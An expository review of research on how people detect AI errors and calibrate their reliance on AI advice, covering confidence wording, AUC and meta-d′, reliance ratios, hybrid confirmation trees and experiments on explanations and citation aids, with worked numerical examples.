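The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included many more doubtful answers than a random selection would. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those used in the experiment. A user who knew from experience that such models are usually right, and so gave every answer an 80% chance of being correct, would be 17 points overconfident in the experiment but 5 points underconfident on the full set. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the trivia questions may therefore come from how the questions were selected.

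This explanation works less well for the other models. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the full set and 55% of the sample. PaLM 2 was right on 51% and 50%, so the selection hardly changed its accuracy, yet its users had the highest ECE. They were overconfident about its answers to these exam questions, although people may well be less overconfident about answers to the easier questions they usually ask.

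AUC depends on which answers the researchers include, though not directly on the share that are wrong. GPT-4o mini's AUC was 0.85 on the full set and 0.78 on the sample. Nobody measured users' AUC on the full set, so the discrimination gap there could be larger or smaller than on the sample.

The figures for matched wording need more caution, because no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. People who used one for a while might learn to take its expressions of doubt seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

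The researchers also had to choose which levels of model confidence to express as "somewhat sure" or "sure", and they picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, this produced an AUC of 0.694. The average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, which is still an improvement on 0.589 but only a little over half as large. A follow-up with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations gave similar gains (AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689), but it relied on the same kind of selection.

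Asking an LLM to sound unsure can also change which answer its explanation supports. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When it was told to write a very short explanation of why it wasn't sure, the explanation ended by supporting a different, wrong option. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check that the explanations still support the answer that users are judging.

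The gaps may well differ for 2026 models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason step by step express their confidence better, but also that longer reasoning often leads to more false statements. Steyvers and colleagues have published their data and code, so a team can run the same test on a current model, preferably with a random sample of questions alongside the selected sample.

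### The ceiling set by the model's own confidence

A user who can judge an answer only by how sure the model sounds can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does. Yona and colleagues argue that this confidence doesn't separate them very well. In the studies they review, AUCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One set of 30 model-task combinations averaged 0.79. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from what they know, and they call this shortfall the discriminative gap. Their figures come from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so they are stronger evidence that the gap existed than that it is permanent.

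To show what an AUC of this size means in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. If the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is low, cutting the error rate to 5% means losing 52% of its right answers. The 5% seems to be a share of all questions, including those the model declines. On that reading, out of 100 questions, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and decline the other 59, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong.

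Users who decide which answers to flag face the same trade-off. The next table shows how many right answers they must flag to catch 80% of the errors, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

| AUC | Example | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Guessing | 80% |
| 0.59 | Users with GPT-3.5's default explanations | 70% |
| 0.69 | Users with matched wording | 56% |
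| 0.75 | GPT-3.5's own confidence | 46% |
| 0.85 | Top of the usual range for models | 27% |
| 0.95 | Higher than the methods Yona and colleagues reviewed | 7% |

Perfect communication of GPT-3.5's uncertainty would thus have brought users from 70% to 46%, a real gain that still leaves many false alarms. Yona and colleagues want models to express as much uncertainty as they have about each answer. By their definition, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They accept that some errors would remain, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the wording can't warn users about those errors.

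The ceiling doesn't apply to users who have information the model lacks or who can check its answers. A programmer who runs the code may find an error even when the model was completely confident. Users with independent knowledge can also combine it with the model's confidence and do better than they would with either alone, which Li and Steyvers tested.

In one study, 110 people watched three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, with its confidence as a number, and could change their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Each person was assigned one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

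| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Best expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people significantly more than the three that were right 66% of the time but had AUCs of 0.89 or less. This is because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. If they followed it on the 55% of trials where it was right and relied on themselves for the rest, they would also get 55% of the remaining trials right, for a total of almost 80%.

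The last column comes from Li and Steyvers's formula for a user who always makes the better choice between their own answer and the AI's. If the user alone is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, then

expected accuracy = *h* × [*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *d* = √2 × z(AUC), *r* = [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)] / *d* − *d*/2, Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The term that begins with *h* covers the trials where the AI's confidence is low and users rely on themselves, and the one after it covers right answers that users take from the AI. The table uses *h* = 0.55 throughout. (When AUC is 0.5, the AI's confidence is useless, and the best choice is simply to follow whoever is more accurate.)

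People came within about four points of the best expected result, but under good conditions. They saw a number instead of a phrase, and they learned what the number meant from constant feedback.

The formula also explains why matched wording in the study by Steyvers and colleagues improved people's judgments of the LLM but not the accuracy of their final answers. People without specialist knowledge get about 35% of such exam questions right on their own. If such a person has an AUC of 0.69 and uses an LLM that is right 55% of the time, their best expected accuracy is 56%, one point more than if they accepted every answer. Even the LLM's doubtful answers were usually more likely to be right than the person's own. A study that measured only final answers would have missed the improvement in error detection.

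### Confidence in AI-assisted answers

To find out whether people can judge their own work with an AI, researchers have to ask them about that work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and a chat window with GPT-4o. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message per problem. After each problem they rated their confidence in their own response, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

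Participants using AI scored about 13 out of 20, three points more than people without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had scored about 17. A second study, with 452 participants, had its own comparison group without AI and paid people for judging their performance accurately. The results were similar, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

In earlier research without AI, people who did badly on such problems tended to overestimate their scores, while people who did well underestimated them. This pattern disappeared when people used the AI. People who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such knowledge may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

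An overestimate of four points doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people missed. Participants could have lost points by accepting wrong answers from GPT-4o or by overriding right ones, and they could have overestimated their scores either way. To find out, researchers would need to compare the participant's answer to each problem with the AI's, and ask how likely the participant thought the AI was to be right.

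Forecasts also need to specify whether people will have the AI, because someone could know exactly how well they work with it and still be wrong about what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. They did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and didn't recognise the decline.

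When people rate their confidence in their own answers, AUC depends on how good they are at the task as well as on how much insight they have. AUC doesn't have this drawback when they rate their confidence in the AI's answers. Someone with weak evidence will often be misled by it, and will then be confident in a wrong answer even if their insight is good. If an unbiased person makes a two-way choice with a d′ of 0.9, even perfect insight gives an AUC of only about 0.65.

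The measure meta-d′ allows for this. It is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the observed link between confidence and accuracy. If meta-d′ equals d′, people's confidence reflects all the information they used to answer. If meta-d′ is much smaller, their confidence reflects much less of that information.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or other people. The researchers had made up the guidance, and it was wrong half the time. Participants rated their confidence in each of their answers from 1 to 5.

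| | AI guidance | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| meta-d′ | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| meta-d′ ÷ d′ | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Pearson and colleagues' d′ measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, although they describe it as the ability to tell real faces from artificial ones. They count a correct answer as a hit when the guidance was right, and an incorrect answer as a false alarm when the guidance was wrong. On average, participants followed the guidance on 76% of the faces where it was right and 43% of those where it was wrong, and these rates give almost the same d′.

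People could therefore detect errors in the guidance moderately well, presumably mostly by looking at the faces. Their confidence in their own answers was far less informative. A meta-d′ of 0.13 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.52, although Pearson and colleagues take the positive meta-d′ values as a sign that people could reflect on their judgments effectively. Estimates from 80 answers and a five-point scale are noisy, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

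The participants rejected more than half of the wrong guidance. If the researchers had recorded only participants' confidence in their own answers, the participants would have seemed almost unable to tell when anything was wrong.

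## Scoring what users do with an AI's advice

Users can doubt an AI's answer and still follow it, so some tests score what users do instead of what they think. This is hard because a user who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or may have already believed that answer.

### Answer first or advice first

In an answer-first (or sequential) test, users answer a question, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. In an advice-first (or concurrent) test, they see the AI's answer from the start and answer only once.

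The car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed participants the AI's advice before they judged the price, so nobody can tell how often those who accepted it would have made the same judgment without it. A test that asks participants to answer before they see the advice shows this directly. Schemmer and colleagues think that whether the advice changed the answer also matters ethically, because it is worse for an AI to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to repeat a mistake the doctor had already made.

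But answering before seeing the AI's advice may change how people respond to it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may cling to an answer because they have already given it. They also point out that in many real settings, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's advice appears. Guo and colleagues prefer to collect a first answer, partly because some people will otherwise copy the AI without forming their own view.

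Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton compared the two protocols in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy or AUC. But people can use advice differently under each protocol and still score similarly on average, and Guo and colleagues later found such differences in the same data.

The time between the two answers matters as well. In a colonoscopy study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 doctors diagnosed 504 lesions without AI, then diagnosed them again at least two weeks later with the AI's diagnoses. After two weeks, few doctors would still feel attached to their first answer. But doctors who watch the same video of a lesion twice may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher could have some participants answer twice without any advice.

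An advice-first test can recover some of the missing information if a separate group answers without the AI. Suppose 40% of this group disagree with the AI's answer to a question, but 30% of the people who see its answer do. Berger and colleagues would estimate that a quarter of those who would have disagreed accepted the advice (10 divided by 40). When people with advice disagree more often than people without it, they set the estimate to zero instead of a negative number. This can make the average too high, because negative estimates no longer offset positive ones that arise by chance. The method also can't score individual users.

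### Two ratios for cases of disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues score only the cases where the AI's advice differs from the user's first answer. When the two agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, it is impossible to tell whether users relied on the AI or on themselves. That leaves two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

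relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a user works through 100 tasks with the following results.

| User's first answer | AI's answer | Tasks | What the user does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
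| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |

Relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The user's final score is 75. The user alone would have scored 60 and the AI alone 80, so the advice raised the user's score by 15 points, but the user would have scored 5 points higher by accepting every AI answer.

Relative AI reliance affects the score more than relative self-reliance does. When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right three times as often as the user, so raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 adds three points, while raising relative self-reliance by 0.1 adds one. If the user still held firm in 4 of the 10 cases in the last row, they would have to switch in at least 27 of the 30 cases above it to beat the AI.

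Relative self-reliance differs from the detection rate, which counts all of the AI's errors. The user rejected 4 of the 20 errors, so the detection rate is 20%, half the relative self-reliance. Relative self-reliance leaves out the ten errors that the user also made. Schemmer and colleagues have a good reason to omit them, since the AI didn't cause the user's mistakes, but the user still failed to detect the AI's errors. A study of error detection should report both figures.

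Researchers need both ratios because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no examples. This looks more like greater willingness to switch answers than better judgment about when to switch.

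The ratios can also be based on very few cases. For the user above, the 95% margin is about ±0.16 for relative AI reliance and ±0.30 for relative self-reliance, even if every decision is independent. Researchers can't fix the number of cases in advance, because it depends on users' first answers. Experts make few initial mistakes that an AI could correct, and novices give few right answers that wrong advice could change. Piloting the questions on similar people helps researchers find a suitable mix. The ratios are least suitable when someone consults a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer, since their "first answer" is only a guess.

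### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

The user in the example lost points both by following wrong advice and by ignoring right advice. Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out whether such a user follows the AI too often, too rarely or on the wrong occasions. They start from the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the user ends up with the AI's answer:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's first answer)

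The user switched in 27 of 40 disagreements (21 times to a right answer and 6 times to a wrong one), so γ is 0.675.

Guo and colleagues compare the user with an ideally rational person who must choose between the same two answers. How well that person can do depends on what they can learn from the cases. Suppose that 30 of the 40 disagreements concern routine cases, and the AI gets 28 of those right. The other ten concern cases that anyone can see are unusual, and the AI gets only two of those right.

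| Quantity | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | Always following whichever of the two is better overall | 80 |
| Benchmark, R | Choosing rationally in each case | 86 |
| Restricted benchmark, Rᵐ | Choosing rationally, but following the AI only as often as the user did | 83.4 |
| Behaviour, B | What the user scored | 75 |

A rational person would follow the AI on the 30 routine cases, getting 28 right, and keep their own answer on the unusual ones, getting 8 right. Adding the 50 cases that both the person and the AI had right gives the benchmark of 86. With only 27 switches, the person does best by using them all on routine cases, for an expected 25.2 right answers from switching and 8.2 from not switching.

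The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that choosing case by case could add. Here it is 6 points. Guo and colleagues divide both kinds of loss by it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = 2.6 / 6 ≈ 0.43

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = 8.4 / 6 = 1.40

The losses add up to more than 1 because the user scored below the baseline. Of the 11 points lost, 8.4 came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Someone who switched in 27 randomly chosen disagreements would have scored 73.5 on average, so the user's judgment about when to switch added only 1.5 points.

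By Guo and colleagues' definition, the user slightly under-relied on the AI, because a rational person would have switched to its answer 30 times. This is true even though the user accepted six of the ten wrong answers that contradicted their own. Telling this user to be more sceptical would probably lower their score, but showing them that the AI struggles with unusual cases might raise it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Most of the participants' loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. They also followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance was why the AI's explanations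 didn't help.

In the rearrest experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently brought them closer to the right overall amount of reliance without helping them tell when the AI was wrong. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that having users answer first will stop them from missing the AI's errors.

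A third experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering their own answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. The two losses are also hard to interpret in such experiments, because dividing by a tiny Δ makes even a small loss look large. Reporting the losses in points as well avoids this problem.

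The hardest part is deciding what a rational person could have known. When every case is a different text, researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right about cases just like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two limits. The upper limit assumes that each case reveals to the rational person which answer is right. In the 100 tasks, this would raise the benchmark from 86 to 90. For the lower limit, they sort similar cases into groups and learn the best choice for each group. They used the upper limit for their main results and report that the lower one supported the same conclusions. Still, a discrimination loss calculated from the upper limit includes errors that no user could have spotted.

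Guo and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. It assumes that users pick either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value between the two. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether users misjudged the AI or themselves.

### When sensible reliance ends badly

Even the rational person in this example would accept two wrong answers on routine cases and reject two right ones on unusual cases. Their relative AI reliance would be 0.93 and their relative self-reliance 0.80. Against a standard of 1.00, those four decisions would count as failures, even though the person could not have chosen better with what they knew.

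According to Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term "outcome-graded reliance" when reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld contrast it with "strategy-graded reliance", which depends on whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right.

The difference is greatest when errors have no visible pattern. Schemmer and colleagues accept that in this situation people should follow whichever is more accurate on average, the AI or themselves. If nothing had distinguished the routine cases from the unusual ones, a user would have done best in the 100 tasks by following the AI every time, scoring 80 with a relative self-reliance of zero. They designed their ratios for tasks where users can recognise a good share of the errors.

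Outcome grading also doesn't account for how close the choice was. If the AI has a 51% chance of being right and the user 49%, the user loses almost nothing on average by choosing the answer less likely to be right. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the user loses a lot. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points partly for this reason.

Grading users on their strategy rather than the outcome can excuse too much, however. A user who follows wrong advice without opening a cited source that would have revealed the error has been careless, even if the AI is right 95% of the time. Whether reliance was reasonable therefore depends on the checks available to the user as well as the AI's record. An organisation that wants to know how many errors get past its staff still needs to score outcomes.

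### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 and found 22 that measured it from people's behaviour. They classed ten as taking the traditional view, which compares the user's final answer with the AI's and ignores the user's first answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which measures whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

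The three views give different names to the same behaviour, as the 100 tasks show.

| First answer, AI, final answer | Tasks | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
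| Wrong, right, wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The traditional view gives 16 cases of over-reliance. The appropriateness view gives 6, since Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean incorrect AI reliance. The dominance view gives 27, most of them cases where the user rightly corrected a mistake. A reader comparing over-reliance rates across three papers could easily think the papers described different users.

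The studies also differ in what they measure. Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance, so at least one study gave the first ratio without the second. Eight reported how often people's answers agreed with the AI's, and eight reported how often people switched answers. In the 100 tasks, these figures would be 87% and 27%, but neither measures whether the user was right to agree or switch.

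Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by publishing the number of cases for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. There are eight combinations. In two of them, which don't occur in the example, the user abandons an answer that the AI shared.

Those counts work only when each answer is clearly right or wrong. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had mostly tested these measures on classification tasks, where people accept or reject a single answer. They found little work on how to score chatbot use, where someone may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and ask a follow-up question about a third.

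### Combining independent judgments

To avoid the problem, Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, a method in which nobody is asked to judge advice. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without AI advice.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. In a task with two options, the expected accuracy of the tree is

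*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right, and the third those where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. For a single person who receives advice, the formula is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*) × relative self-reliance + (1 − *h*)*a* × relative AI reliance

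The tree replaces both ratios with the second person's accuracy. It does better than an advised user when people are better at the task than at judging the AI's advice. With the figures from the 100 tasks (*h* = 0.6, *a* = 0.8 and ratios of 0.40 and 0.70), the tree would be right 74.4% of the time, slightly less often than the advised user at 75.2%.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They paired people who had worked without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall. In four of the datasets, the difference was so small, or the data so sparse, that the tree may have had no real advantage.

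The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised people who ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second people who were right | 71% | 47% |

Out of 100 cases, advised people would end up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, and second people in about 21. Advised people mostly kept their own answers whether or not the AI was right. Their rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong bias towards rejecting the advice, whereas many studies report gullibility. In six of the datasets, people had answered before they saw the advice, so attachment to their first answers may explain part of the bias.

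Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to predict whether the tree or the advised person would do better, based on people's discrimination and response bias. The prediction was correct in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some with explanations and some with people of different ability. On the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, simply accepting more of the AI's advice would have worked as well as the tree.

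The tree needs people who are reasonably good at the task. With two options, it amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the vote beats the AI alone only when each person is right more than two thirds of the time. For people of middling ability, the tree did 9.7 points better than AI advice when the second person was highly accurate, and 3.3 points worse when the second person was weak.

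The tree also takes more human work. Depending on the task, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person, whereas the advised people worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this extra human judgment rather than from independence. A fairer comparison would give advised people the same amount of extra help. The results are also simulated. Nobody in these datasets knew they were settling a disagreement, and people who did know might take more care or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

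The tree has a more serious weakness if the main goal is to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree's final answers were right about 12 percentage points less often than those of people given advice. If the first person made the same mistake as the AI, the case never reached a second person, and when a case did reach one, that person often made the AI's mistake.

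## Testing whether explanations and checking aids help

Developers try to help users catch more of an AI's errors by adding aids to its answers, such as explanations, links to sources, questions to consider before accepting an answer, or critiques written by another model. Researchers test whether an aid works by comparing how people judge the same answers with and without it.

### The with-and-without comparison

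The tests with and without the aid need to use the same right and wrong answers. Each person can see half of the answers with the aid and half without it, and other people can see the halves swapped, so that hard questions and careful people are spread evenly across both conditions. An aid with lasting effects, such as a lesson in spotting errors, needs separate groups for the two conditions.

Researchers should score right and wrong answers separately. Suppose people judge 20 right and 20 wrong answers without help, and the same numbers with each of two aids.

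| | No aid | Aid X | Aid Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers accepted | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | 80.5% | 69% | 82.5% |

Both aids cut over-reliance from 60% to 40%, but only Y made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. X made people reject more of both, which would make their decisions much worse with an AI that is right nine times in ten.

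To test for this difference, researchers can add two terms to the mixed-effects probit model for d′: whether the aid is present, and the interaction between that and whether the answer is wrong. The interaction coefficient is the change in d′, which is about 0.5 for Y and zero for X. The coefficient for the aid alone measures how much more readily people flag right answers when they have the aid, and it is zero for Y and about 0.5 for X. With 200 judgments of wrong answers and 200 of right ones in each version, the 95% margin on the change in d′ is about ±0.4, even if all the judgments are independent. A test of that size could detect Y's effect but might miss an effect half as large.

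The comparison is more informative if it also includes a version without any AI answers, which shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway. The test should also include cases where the aid itself is wrong, such as a poor explanation of a right answer or a checker's false alarm. Otherwise, people can do well just by accepting whatever the aid indicates.

### Explanations that made people agree more

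In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, meaning sincere, specific and about the student's effort. Everyone judged 20 examples in each of five versions of the task. One version had no AI. In the other four, GPT-4 had labelled the praise as effective or not, and the researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20.

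The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

| | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% | 0.41 |
| Label and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% | 0.35 |
| Label and highlighted passages | 72% | 15% | 73% | 0.44 |
| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 78% | 12% | 75% | 0.40 |

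Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, but neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy. People became more willing to agree with GPT-4 but no better at telling when it was wrong. On the examples that GPT-4 got wrong, seeing its label raised people's error rate from 53% when they worked alone to 71%.

To keep people from losing confidence in the AI, the researchers made sure its first five labels were right in every version. Over-reliance might have been lower if people had seen an early mistake.

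Tutors were more sceptical of GPT-4's labels than non-tutors were. They followed fewer wrong labels but also rejected more right ones. When shown only labels, both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with factual questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people. People relied more on an LLM's answer when it came with supporting details, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Wrong answers could therefore be harder to catch when a model explains them more coherently.

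### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

People often overlook flaws in an AI's visible reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, in some versions, removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the verdict so that it matched the label in an existing set of moral scenarios half the time.

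| Reasoning | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it didn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Step missing | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

People were more likely to report an error in the reasoning when the verdict clashed with the label, even if the reasoning was sound. When the verdict matched the label, they missed nearly half of the contradictions. They seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked its conclusion, so asking users to review an AI's reasoning may help least when they already agree with the answer.

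Park and colleagues also varied the wording, using words such as "perhaps" and "might" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. People reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, although their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection.

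The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they apparently include responses to sound reasoning. The three flawed kinds alone would average about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, as a change in response bias would. The effect looked largest when a step was missing, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support. Either way, a confident tone makes users less likely to object. But a developer who removed the confident words might get more objections without improving their accuracy, unless the wording also matched the model's confidence.

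Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning. It therefore can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it.

### Reasoning that is easier to check

The layout of the reasoning can make a large difference. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. If a solution was wrong, the students had to say which step contained the error.

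One group read ordinary text. The other three saw the same steps in an interactive form, as highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph of boxes joined by arrows. For a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide, for example, the arrows might lead from the number of tiles to a width of 60 inches and then to 5 feet. All three interactive versions showed the problem beside the solution, summarised the known quantities and gave each quantity its own colour.

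| | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of figures is a weak measure of whether students could tell wrong solutions from correct ones. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The experiment also barely measured false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution.

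The share of faulty steps that students located is much better evidence. A student who is suspicious in general still wouldn't know which step is wrong, and picking one at random would succeed only 14% to 25% of the time. Students located a significantly larger share with each of the three interactive versions than with plain text.

The three versions didn't differ reliably in how well students judged the solutions. Their shared features, such as the problem summary and the colours, may therefore matter more than the graph. The statistics also need checking, because the paper prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12) for judgments, located steps and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The comparisons between individual groups have their own test results, but repeating the experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would be more convincing.

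### Sources and links to the data

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* that the sources also increased reliance on right answers. An aid that has both effects must have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

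Law and colleagues built a chatbot that calculates figures from a company's own data. Because a web page can't confirm such figures, the chatbot's citations link each one to the analysis behind it. For example, a user can point at the percentage of shoppers who abandoned their carts (31.3%) and see which visitors the analysis included, how many put something in a cart and how many went on to the checkout.

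They tested the citations in two experiments with 90 people each. One group saw only the chatbot's statements about an online shop, another also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the citations. All the statements in the first experiment were right, so it could show only that citations and code made people more accepting. In the second, the researchers planted errors in four of the ten statements. One gave the share of visits that came from email across all ages as the share for people aged 45 to 70. People rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate).

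| | Right statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

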